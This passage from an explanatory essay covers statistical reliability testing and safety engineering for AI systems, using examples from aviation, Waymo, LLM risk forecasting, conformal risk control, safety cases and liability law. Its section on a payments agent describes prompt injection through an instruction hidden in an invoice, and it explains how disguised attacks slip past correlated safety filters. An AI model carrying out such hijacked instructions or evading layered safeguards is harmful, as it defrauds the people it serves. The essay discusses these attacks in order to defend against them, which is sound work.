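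Good products can also fail the test. One with a true failure rate of one in ten million, ten times better than the claim, would pass only 74 percent of the time. A maker that wants to allow for one failure has to plan for about 4.7 million tests from the start, because it can't keep adding tests after a failure until the result looks good.

### Small risks and many uses

If one use causes harm with probability p, the chance of at least one harm in n independent uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day for 50 years asks 182,500 questions. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, that person has about a 17 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

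Two AI agents can have the same average success rate, like the two systems that failed once per 1,000 prompts, but differ in how consistently they complete a task. Suppose an agent completes 90 percent of its tasks on average, and a company gives it each task eight times, with each attempt independent. If every task has a 90 percent chance of success, the agent will succeed all eight times on about 43 percent of tasks, because 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. If it always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, its average is still 90 percent, but it will succeed all eight times on 90 percent of tasks. For an average success rate of a, the share of tasks that succeed on all k independent attempts can be anywhere from aᵏ to a. A buyer who needs the same job done correctly every day should ask for that share as well as the average.

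### One failure in a billion hours

For some safety-critical aircraft systems, the target is fewer than one failure in a billion hours, which is much stricter than one in a million. By the rule of three, showing this with tests alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years of running a single copy.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli at NASA considered an even harder case, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see it fail once.

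| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Engineers had hoped to avoid the wait by using the record of past repairs. Each time a program fails, programmers fix the fault, and the failure rate usually falls. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this record and predicts the rate after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli tried such a model on a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98 percent of inputs after one repair to 0.08 percent after six. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure rate below three per million billion inputs. On the fitted curve, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach that rate, and just finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

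Their calculation has an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system received only one input a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could demonstrate the same reliability in about 16 days, because it would receive so few inputs during a flight. Flight computers receive inputs far more often than that. Language models are closer to the exception, because a company can send a model millions of prompts at the same time.

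Checking the answers is slower. At one minute per answer, a person would need 50,000 hours to check three million, which is about 25 years of full-time work. Another AI model can do the grading, but if it wrongly flags one in 1,000 safe answers, it will produce about 3,000 false alarms. If it misses half of all harmful answers at random, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is twice as high after a test that finds none. If it always misses one type of harmful answer, running more tests won't reveal that type.

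Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion about testing using a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an engineer starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally plausible, then watches a program run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is then t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the engineer should give it an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, but only about one chance in a thousand of surviving the next million.

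Other evidence, such as a proof or a very simple design, may justify more confidence than tests alone, but someone has to show that it does. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the levels of reliability that anyone can claim on scientific grounds "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends testing with random inputs for its most demanding safety level, but also acknowledges that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

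### What driverless cars have shown

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same mathematics to driverless cars. Americans were dying in traffic at a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars were at least as safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. At the time, no developer had logged much more than a million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before they went on sale.

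Testing for less severe harms takes far fewer miles because they happen more often. Americans suffered about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven, so just under four million miles without an injury would support the same claim about injuries.

Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had almost reached the 275 million miles. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, and the San Francisco and Atlanta areas. Most of those miles came from a public taxi service, so passengers and other road users were exposed to the risk while the evidence accumulated.

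Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or about three where human drivers would have had 58. Three is a small number, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because a 95 percent confidence interval around three events reaches to about nine, which would still be 84 percent fewer crashes.

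Waymo reports that its cars have an 82 percent lower rate of crashes with any injury than human drivers. To get that figure, Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes it assumes nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 percent, so most of the reduction doesn't depend on the assumption.

The results for single cities show how much the number of miles matters. Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, a 100 percent reduction in both cities, but only the Los Angeles result is strong evidence that its serious crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. Over the same 67 million miles in Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes, and their chance of having none is about one in 20,000. Over the 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, they would have had about two, and their chance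 of having none is about 15 percent.

Waymo publishes the data on the rides it sells, so independent work is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. Robotaxi companies had to report even tiny bumps, which human drivers rarely report. The researchers therefore read descriptions of hundreds of incidents and judged which ones would have led a reasonable person to call the police.

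Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Its rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 60 to 75 percent. The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, although that figure is based on two crashes.

The study's 50 million miles are too few to show whether Waymo has a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. None of the crashes was fatal, but at the human rate Waymo would have had only about one fatal crash over that distance, and a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo still doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. The 275-million-mile requirement assumes no deaths. With one death, it would rise to about 435 million miles.

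Teoh and colleagues give several reasons for caution. About half the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. The comparison included drunk and distracted human drivers, and having fewer crashes than that group does not make a car "safe". Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver would be harder to meet, and nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. The results also apply only to Waymo, since no other operator published the mileage the researchers needed.

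Even with these caveats, this is unusually good evidence that Waymo's cars get into far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do on the city streets where the cars have driven.

That claim did not cover freeways. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo's driverless cars off freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, calling the cars an "imminent hazard", and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that the company could still point to its low crash rates. Both California and Waymo could be right, because a car can be safer than human drivers on city streets and still handle construction zones badly at 65 miles an hour.

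### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A company can release a language model to millions of people within hours, so it may want to know about a one-in-a-billion failure before it has run a billion tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate such risks from far fewer tests.

An ordinary test records only whether a prompt produced a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability that each prompt will produce one. They can calculate the probability of a particular piece of text directly from the probabilities the model gives to its tokens. This distinguishes a prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer from one with a one-in-a-trillion chance, though both would almost certainly pass an ordinary test.

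They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict rare floods, to look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the sample gets larger. Suppose, for example, that the worst of 100 prompts has a 10⁻⁶ chance of a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it will shrink by the same fraction with each further tenfold increase in prompts.

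| Number of prompts | Exponent | Chance of harm from the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 1 million | 1.19 | about 1 in 15 |

Tests on 1,000 prompts would probably have shown no harm, but the forecast is that a million users would include someone whose prompt fails about once in 15 tries.

Jones and colleagues checked forecasts of this kind against sets of prompts up to about 1,000 times the size of the test sample. They could predict how often dangerous prompts would appear even when none had appeared in the test. They also compared their method with fitting a log-normal curve, which is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, to all the prompts. The log-normal method moderately underestimated the most extreme prompts, and so badly underestimated how often prompts would cross a dangerous threshold.

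This improves on counting failures because it uses information that a pass/fail test discards. It still requires an operating profile, because the test prompts have to come from the same mix as the real ones. Somebody also has to specify the harmful behaviour before anyone can estimate its probability.

### Measuring agents

Agents can do harm through their actions as well as their words, so a single success rate leaves out a lot. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness, predictability and safety in addition to consistency. For robustness, they make tools fail or change the conditions of a task, then divide the agent's accuracy in those tests by its normal accuracy. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80 to 60 percent scores 0.75. For predictability, they ask how confident the agent is and calculate the chance that it was more confident on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen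 failure. At a score of 0.5, a user can't use the agent's confidence to decide when to check its work.

The safety measure has two parts. The first is the share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule, such as a ban on exposing personal data. The second is 1 minus the average severity of the violations, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1.

Separating frequency from severity follows the engineers' definition of risk, but an average severity score can hide a catastrophic failure. If an agent breaks rules on 100 tasks and every violation is low-severity, it scores 0.75 for severity. If one of those violations is catastrophic instead, the score falls only to 0.7425. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes it as common for most of an agent's failures to be benign and a few to be catastrophic. A buyer should therefore ask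 for the number of severe violations as well as the average.

The same review warns that the choice of agent can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge that grades them. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for any of this variation, so a stated confidence of 95 percent is often too high.

### What safety benchmarks measure

Most AI companies report safety through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests that let people compare models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks. Of these, 81 percent tested only for risks that researchers already knew about, mostly with prompts written in advance, and only two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. The main or only result was a pass/fail rate in 79 percent, and just 36 distinguished harms by severity.

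Yu and colleagues object to calling a benchmark's failure rate the "probability" of unsafe behaviour. A benchmark might contain equal numbers of prompts about self-harm and sex, but real users don't ask about them equally often. For each subject, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of prompts that a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations on that subject. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and a large collection of real chats.

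| Subject | Refusal rate | Share of real prompts | Estimated unrefused prompts per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

The last column shows the formula's results for the published inputs. Yu and colleagues report about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, but those figures don't follow from their inputs. The mistake doesn't affect their argument, since the estimates still differ by a factor of hundreds while the refusal rates look similar.

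These estimates don't yet measure risk. Eleven unrefused prompts about self-harm may matter more than 9,000 about sex between adults, and the prompts in a benchmark may be harder or easier to refuse than real ones on the same subject. Yu and colleagues also note that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. But their adjustment does account for the operating profile, which a refusal rate alone leaves out.

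### Conformal risk control

All these methods measure a system as it is, whereas conformal risk control adjusts the system until its average error is below a chosen limit. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), by Angelopoulos and colleagues, proves that under a few conditions this works for any model, however opaque.

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise medical records and wants the chance that a summary contains an invented statement to be at most 5 percent. The software gives each sentence a confidence score, and the hospital can delete every sentence that scores below a threshold it sets. A higher threshold deletes more sentences, so it cannot increase the chance of an invented statement.

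It takes 999 records, has doctors check the summaries, and tries different thresholds. In general, with n examples and a limit of α, it chooses the lowest threshold for which:

(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Each L is the loss on one example, which here is 1 if the shortened summary contains an invention and 0 if it doesn't. With 999 records and a limit of 5 percent, up to 49 summaries may contain an invention. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the worst possible result on the next patient, which is a summary that contains an invention.

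The proof depends on exchangeability, which means the order of the examples carries no information. If someone shuffled the 999 old records with the next patient's, each of the 1,000 would be equally likely to be the new one. At most 50 of the 1,000 summaries contain an invention, even if the new one does, so the chance that the new one is among them is at most 5 percent.

*CARE* (2026) uses this method to control hallucinations in medical summaries. It uses a different statistical procedure for omissions because they depend on two settings at once. Omissions matter here because the easiest way to avoid inventing anything is to delete the whole summary. The method's theorem requires a setting cautious enough to keep every example within the limit, as *NL2RCtrl* (2026) explains, and many products do nothing useful at that setting. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends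 the guarantees to systems with several settings, where more caution can increase the loss.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over patients and over the records that the hospital might have used for calibration. The rate of harm can therefore be much higher among patients with a rare disease. The method also still needs data on rare harms. For a limit of one in a million, the formula requires at least 999,999 examples without any harm. That is about a third of the number from the rule of three, because the method guarantees a low average rate rather than 95 percent confidence that the particular system on sale meets the limit.

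### When the assumptions fail

Products often violate the assumptions of exchangeability and independence. In a December 2025 email discussion called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini defended Kalra and Paddock's calculation but noted that it assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same.

Dependence between tests is the easiest problem to overlook. Testers may reach three million prompts by rewording 1,000 basic prompts 3,000 times each. If the model responds the same way to every rewording of a prompt, they have effectively run only 1,000 tests, and finding no failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate of three in 1,000 instead of one in a million. Failures can also depend on each other after release. A faulty update may reach every customer on the same afternoon, so the 1,000 harms expected in a billion uses could all happen at about the same time.

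A change in how a product is used can make a correct estimate of its failure rate wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one in 1,000 questions about mixing medicines and never to anything else. If these questions make up one in 1,000 of the total, its overall rate of dangerous answers is one in a million. If a pharmacy then installs it to answer only these questions, the rate becomes one in 1,000, although nobody has changed the model. Testers can guard against this by reporting a separate rate for each kind of use. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) partly corrects for gradual change by giving more weight to recent or similar examples. The guarantee still weakens as conditions change, by an amount that is hard to measure.

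Three million failure-free tests of last month's model are evidence about this month's updated model only if someone can argue that the changes did not matter. Waymo combines all its software releases in its crash statistics because dividing the miles between them would leave too few for each. The combined figures are reasonable for judging the service so far, but a dangerous new release would barely affect them at first, so Waymo assesses each release separately before using it, with simulations and other evidence.

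Adversaries are the hardest case because their prompts don't follow any operating profile. An attacker can keep sending a prompt that ordinary users would almost never write. Even the forecasts by Jones and colleagues assume that prompts arrive at random, but an attacker learns from each failure and searches for a better prompt.

A company can still make a probabilistic claim about attackers if it counts each attacking team as one test. It could claim that a skilled team with 1,000 hours and specified tools has at most a probability p of getting through. If ten independent teams all fail, the company can claim with 95 percent confidence only that the next such team has less than a 26 percent chance of success. To lower that figure to 1 percent, it would need 299 such teams to all fail, and it would have to repeat the tests after any update that might have changed the result.

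## Making a system safe around a part that is not

The next attack on an AI agent may succeed, however many it has survived. A company that cannot show its agent is trustworthy can still limit the harm when the agent goes wrong. Lift makers have long done this by fitting a brake that grips the guide rails if the car falls too fast, so passengers do not need an unbreakable cable.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

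*System safety engineering* (2014) quotes Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*: "Safety is a system property, not a component property." The Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses, is a good example. Some of its software came from an earlier machine, the Therac-20, where the same code had hurt nobody. The Therac-20 had separate hardware that prevented the beam from firing with dangerous settings. The manufacturer left that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software. Inspecting the code alone could not have shown whether it was safe, because that depended on the machine around it.

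Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, apply the principle to AI models. They give the example of a phishing email, which can read just like an honest one. The malicious part is the web page it links to, which the model never sees. A developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. They therefore recommend putting most defences where attackers use the output, with tools such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They also think a company can detect misuse more easily by reviewing hundreds of requests from one account than by judging each request alone.

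*AI safety is not a model property* (2024) applies its claim mainly to misuse, and less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. It also accepts that a model should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements for either side don't help. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, and both imply that a buyer who hears that a model is "safe" still knows little about the safety of a product that lets the model spend money.

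### A payments agent with a spending cap

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trusting the AI part of a system as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler "guards", some of which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. It could build the system like this:

1. The agent reads an invoice and proposes a payment, giving the supplier's account, the amount and the invoice number. It has no access to the bank.
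2. A short, ordinary program called the checker holds the bank password and compares each proposal with fixed rules.
3. The rules allow a payment only if the account is on a list that the agent cannot edit, the amount is at most £500, the day's total stays within £2,000, and nobody has already paid an invoice with that number.
4. If a proposal breaks a rule, or the checker cannot read it, no money moves and an employee looks at the invoice.

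The last step puts the system in a safe state, meaning one it can stay in without causing harm while someone fixes the problem.

Engineers can prove that the daily cap works. Let S be the total paid so far today and a the proposed payment, both in pounds. The checker pays only if a > 0 and S + a ≤ 2,000, and then adds a to S. S starts the day at zero, and each payment leaves it at or below 2,000, so the total never exceeds £2,000.

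The proof doesn't depend on how the agent behaves, so the cap holds even if the agent is nondeterministic, its engineers don't understand it, and an attacker has taken it over with an instruction hidden in an invoice. This makes the design a practical way to manage prompt injection, which the NCSC advises organisations to treat as a residual risk.

But small details of the checker matter. Without the condition a > 0, a proposal to pay −£1,000 might lower the recorded total without bringing any money back, allowing another £1,000 of spending. The checker must also handle proposals one at a time. If the total is £1,500 and two £500 proposals arrive together, both may pass because each is checked against the old total, and the company will have paid £2,500.

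| Harm | With the checker in place |
|---|---|
| The agent misreads £500.00 and pays £50,000 | Impossible |
| A hidden instruction sends money to a thief's account | Impossible unless the account is on the list |
| The agent pays the same invoice twice | Still possible if it misreads the invoice number |
| The agent pays a listed supplier for goods that never arrived | Still possible, up to the cap |
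| An urgent bill goes unpaid | Still possible, and perhaps more likely |

"Impossible" here depends on the agent having no other way to spend money, such as a credit card saved in its web browser, and on employees keeping the list accurate. A fraudster who persuades employees to change a supplier's bank details can get round the checker without deceiving the AI.

The cap limits how fast the company can lose money, but not how much it can lose over time. At £2,000 a day, a hijacked agent could spend £730,000 in a year. If someone compares the payments with deliveries every week and always notices the fraud, the company can lose at most £14,000 before that check.

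Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish an error, a wrong value inside a system, from a failure, a departure from how the system should behave. A proposal to pay £50,000 is an error, and the checker prevents it from becoming a failure. They also divide failures into safe and unsafe. A train that breaks down and stops has failed safely. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its designers have to find another safe state or keep it flying despite the fault. Stopping a payment may also be dangerous, for example if the bill is for a clinic's oxygen.

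### Checkers that need to perceive

The checker can enforce the cap reliably because an amount of money is already a number. It is much worse at catching duplicate invoices because it depends on the agent to read the invoice number. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same difficulty with driverless cars. A car's guard, like the warehouse robot, usually needs AI to recognise what is around it, so it may make the same mistake as the system it guards.

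Bloomfield and Rushby's remedies include using different kinds of guard, adding layers, and defining narrow operating conditions for each task. Guards can also be checked by other guards, as long as the last one is simple enough for engineers to verify, like the rule that stops the warehouse robot whenever anything comes too close. They accept that many systems will need both guards and better AI, since no simple guard can handle all the perception a system needs.

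### When layers fail together

Suppose an AI product has two safeguards and each misses one attack in 100. Many people would multiply the two figures and conclude that only one attack in 10,000 gets past both. But the correct formula is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The second factor is one in 100 only if the safeguards fail independently. Each could still miss one attack in 100 overall if a small share of attacks were so well disguised that both safeguards always missed them, and the safeguards failed independently on the rest.

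| Share of attacks that both always miss | Attacks that get past both |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 925 |
| 0.5% | about 1 in 199 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 |

In the last row, the second safeguard adds nothing. In the second row, one attack in 1,000 makes the pair fail nearly eleven times as often as simple multiplication predicts. An attacker who can learn which disguises work will use them far more often than once in 1,000 attempts.

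Engineers once hoped to get independent failures by having separate teams write versions of the same program. The versions would run together and vote on the answer, so that a fault in one would not matter. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program for a simplified missile-defence problem, using radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same case far more often than independence would predict. Many of the shared failures came from the same difficult geometry.

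In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed an entry test of 200 cases. On a million further cases, at least two programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 times if they had failed independently. The failures again clustered in a few kinds of mistake, often where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Using a different company's model or another language did not remove the overlap.

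Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 of the million cases on average, and a group of three with majority voting failed on 131. If the failures had been independent, a group of three would have averaged less than half a failure per million cases, since the chance that at least two programs fail on the same case is about 3p², where p is the single-program failure rate, 0.000387.

The failures were also spread unevenly across the groups. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures, so the other 5,452 must have averaged about 416 each, slightly more than a single program. A company that picked three programs at random had about a two-in-three chance of an excellent system and a one-in-three chance of paying for three programs and getting the reliability of one. It would need a trusted set of correct answers to find out which it had.

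Testing for independence can also require many tests. About 300 tests without a miss support a claim that one safeguard misses at most one attack in 100. If two such safeguards fail independently, testing each one separately takes about 600 tests in total and supports a claim that the pair misses at most one attack in 10,000. Testing that claim directly takes about 30,000. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that aircraft need.

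Layers protect better when they work in different ways. A second AI filter trained on similar data may miss the same disguised instruction as the first. The spending cap doesn't try to recognise attacks, so disguising an attack doesn't get it past the cap. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* similarly argues that the most effective measures are usually not duplicates. Its examples include removing hazards, separating parts so that one cannot disturb another, and fitting interlocks, which physically or logically block a dangerous action.

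### Standards for AI components

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems, such as the payments checker, working correctly. Its established standards assume that engineers write a specification and then build something to meet it, but much of a machine-learning system's behaviour comes from data. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) found that mature functional-safety standards did not cover AI and that some explicitly forbade it.

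TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a protective function, conventional functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers develop protective functions. The payments checker belongs with the conventional functions. The measures ISO/IEC describe include a "supervision function" that keeps a system's behaviour within safe limits. They also warn that a model that keeps learning after its safety tests will gradually move away from the tested behaviour.

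ISO and the IEC are replacing the report with a technical specification in several parts, TS 22440. BSI, the British standards body, says a joint group of AI and functional-safety specialists is writing it. The first part will contain requirements for engineers to use alongside existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards body. The third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, gives examples. It was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on April 11, 2026, so companies could not yet build to a finished text.

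Carmakers already have a standard for products that do harm without breaking, ISO 21448 (2022), which covers the "safety of the intended functionality". Suppose an automatic braking system mistakes a metal sign above the road for an obstacle and brakes hard on a motorway. No part has broken and the software has run as written, but the system could not reliably tell signs from obstacles. Under the standard, engineers look for situations that trigger such limitations, including situations they do not yet know about. This approach suits AI well because a model that misreads an image or invents a fact usually hasn't broken down either.

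UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, applies to autonomous products such as driverless cars. It requires the manufacturer to build a safety case that addresses a long list of subjects. It does not specify how safe a vehicle must be.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It begins with a claim and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence that a reviewer can inspect. For the payments agent, the main claim might be that a hijacked agent cannot cost the company more than £14,000. That claim needs three others:

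- The checker enforces the daily cap, which the proof and an inspection of the code support.
- The agent has no other way to move money, which a security test supports.
- Someone will notice improper payments within a week, which practice exercises with fake invoices support.

None of these claims is about how well the agent behaves, so in Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the case takes no "credit" for the trustworthiness of the AI. A claim that the agent will usually pay the right bills would have to take such credit, and it would need the statistical evidence that is so hard to collect.

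Reviewers can easily be too generous to an argument written to persuade them. In Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method, engineers therefore write doubts, called "defeaters", into the case itself. One defeater might be that the agent's browser has a saved credit card. The engineers must refute it with evidence, change the design, or leave it in the case as a residual doubt and explain why they consider it tolerable. Refuted doubts stay on record so that later reviewers can check the answers.

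Engineers can also put rough numbers on their doubts. Suppose they think there is a 0.1 percent chance that the claim about the cap is false, a 2 percent chance that the agent has another way to move money, and a 5 percent chance that nobody notices the payments in time. If the main claim holds whenever none of these problems occurs, the chance that it is false is at most 0.1 + 2 + 5, or 7.1 percent. This limit holds even if the problems are not independent, whereas multiplying the miss rates of two safeguards requires independence. Better monitoring could remove most of the 7.1 percent, while a perfect proof of the cap would reduce it only to 7 percent.

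The percentages are still judgements, and the sum leaves out any assumption that nobody thought to write down. People can also come to treat a safety case as a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that many people assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after decades of flying, and that this assumption had undermined the work on the safety case. A reviewer who has no stake in the answer and has the authority to reject the case gives some protection against this.

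A safety case also goes out of date when the product changes. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) includes periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument while the vehicles are in use. If the company gave the payments agent a new model, the proof of the cap would still hold, but the company would need to check again that the agent had no other way to spend money.

### Chatbots without a boundary

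The payments agent has one job, and the company can state its worst outcome in pounds. A general-purpose chatbot is used for many tasks, and its words may cause harm directly. For example, a frightened reader may act on a wrong dose of medicine before any other safeguard can take effect.

Jeffrey Snover, who created Microsoft's PowerShell software, argues in *Chatbots* that making a general chatbot safe is "a mathematical impossibility". He begins as a safety engineer would, by defining the system, its goal and the losses to avoid. The chatbot's goal is to answer whatever the user asks, which Snover calls an infinite goal with an infinite range of possible losses. Engineers therefore have no boundary to defend and cannot write a complete set of requirements. Companies can only list bad outputs and block new ones as they appear.

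However, Snover considers a "Chatbot for X" entirely feasible. A bank would define what its chatbot is for, such as account inquiries, loan applications and fraud alerts. Software would then check each question and answer, and block any that fell outside those uses. Snover compares this to what happened after Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, when manufacturers had to redesign cars to protect people in a crash.

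Khlaaf reached a similar view of general models through a different argument. Engineers of automated vehicles define an "operational design domain", the set of conditions a vehicle can handle, such as dry roads in daylight. Khlaaf argues that without such a definition, an AI model has too many possible uses and risks for anyone to evaluate its safety, and recommends writing one for each application.

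Khlaaf's version is better, because an infinite list of possible harms does not make acceptable safety mathematically impossible. Suppose the most likely kind of harm has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in a conversation, the next half that chance, and so on forever. The chances add up to only two in a million. A company would have trouble showing that its chatbot's risks shrink like this, since it cannot measure harms that nobody has thought of, but that is a problem of evidence rather than a mathematical limit. Snover's argument works against claims of absolute safety or a guarantee covering every possible conversation, but engineers don't normally mean either of these by "safe".

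The bounded chatbot is also less secure than Snover suggests. "You can skip this month's mortgage payment without a penalty" is about banking, so it would pass a check on its subject even if it were false and someone lost their home by believing it. Snover concedes that the checks don't guarantee correctness, but regards the remaining mistakes as normal software problems. Some are, such as a wrong formula for loan eligibility. A language model's invented answer is harder to fix, because programmers can't find a faulty line of code and correct it. Deciding whether a sentence is about banking also takes some understanding of language, so the checker will probably be another AI model that makes mistakes of its own.

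The best objection came from a reader's comment on Snover's essay. A customer whose bank refuses a loan wants to know why, and a good explanation may involve credit law, the state of the economy and the customer's other debts. The reader concluded that the boundary of "Banking" is the boundary of "Everything". A bank could keep its chatbot narrow and pass difficult questions to employees, but customers would find it less useful. The reader also described leaving a cautious chatbot for a less constrained one when a question matters. If many people do that, a safer product may not make its users much safer.

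The objection is strong for conversation but weak for actions. The payments cap limits what the agent can do with money, so it works just as well whatever the agent talks about. A company can therefore sell an assistant that answers any question but can act only through narrow tools, each with its own checker. Snover is optimistic about a similar design, in which a single front end passes requests to many specialised AI systems that engineers can certify as safe.

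Bloomfield and Rushby give resilience a larger role in general-purpose AI, which means accepting that some failures will happen and preparing to recover from them. They do not consider resilience enough where the harm would be irreversible or have very serious consequences for society. The same distinction can help with a chatbot's ordinary answers, because people can usually recover from a bad recipe but may not recover from a wrong dose of medicine. The chatbot could discuss recipes freely and send questions about doses to a separate program that looks up approved figures and refers the user to a pharmacist when it finds none. The chatbot could still give a dangerous answer if it failed to recognise that someone was asking about a dose.

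## When the law calls a product defective

If a chatbot tells someone to take the wrong dose of a medicine and that person falls ill, a court may have to decide who pays. Product liability law lets injured people claim compensation from a product's maker, but only if the product was defective, not merely risky. A cook who cuts a finger on a well-made knife has no claim. Four justices took a similar view of risk in the Benzene decision.

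### Three kinds of defect

Most American courts distinguish three kinds of defect. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set them out in 1998 in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law that many courts consult.

| Kind of defect | Test | For a kitchen knife |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The item departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was | One knife in the batch has a cracked blade |
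| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and without it the product is not reasonably safe | Every handle gets slippery when wet, and a ridged one would cost a few cents more |
| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and without them the product is not reasonably safe | A ceramic blade can shatter on frozen food, and the box doesn't mention it |

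The classic example of a manufacturing defect is the Coca-Cola bottle that exploded in the hand of Gladys Escola, a waitress, and cut it badly. In 1944 the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict in her favor. The majority let the jury infer that the bottler had been careless. Justice Roger Traynor argued separately that makers should be liable even when they have not been careless, because they can insure against such injuries and spread the cost among their customers. American courts widely adopted that view in the 1960s.

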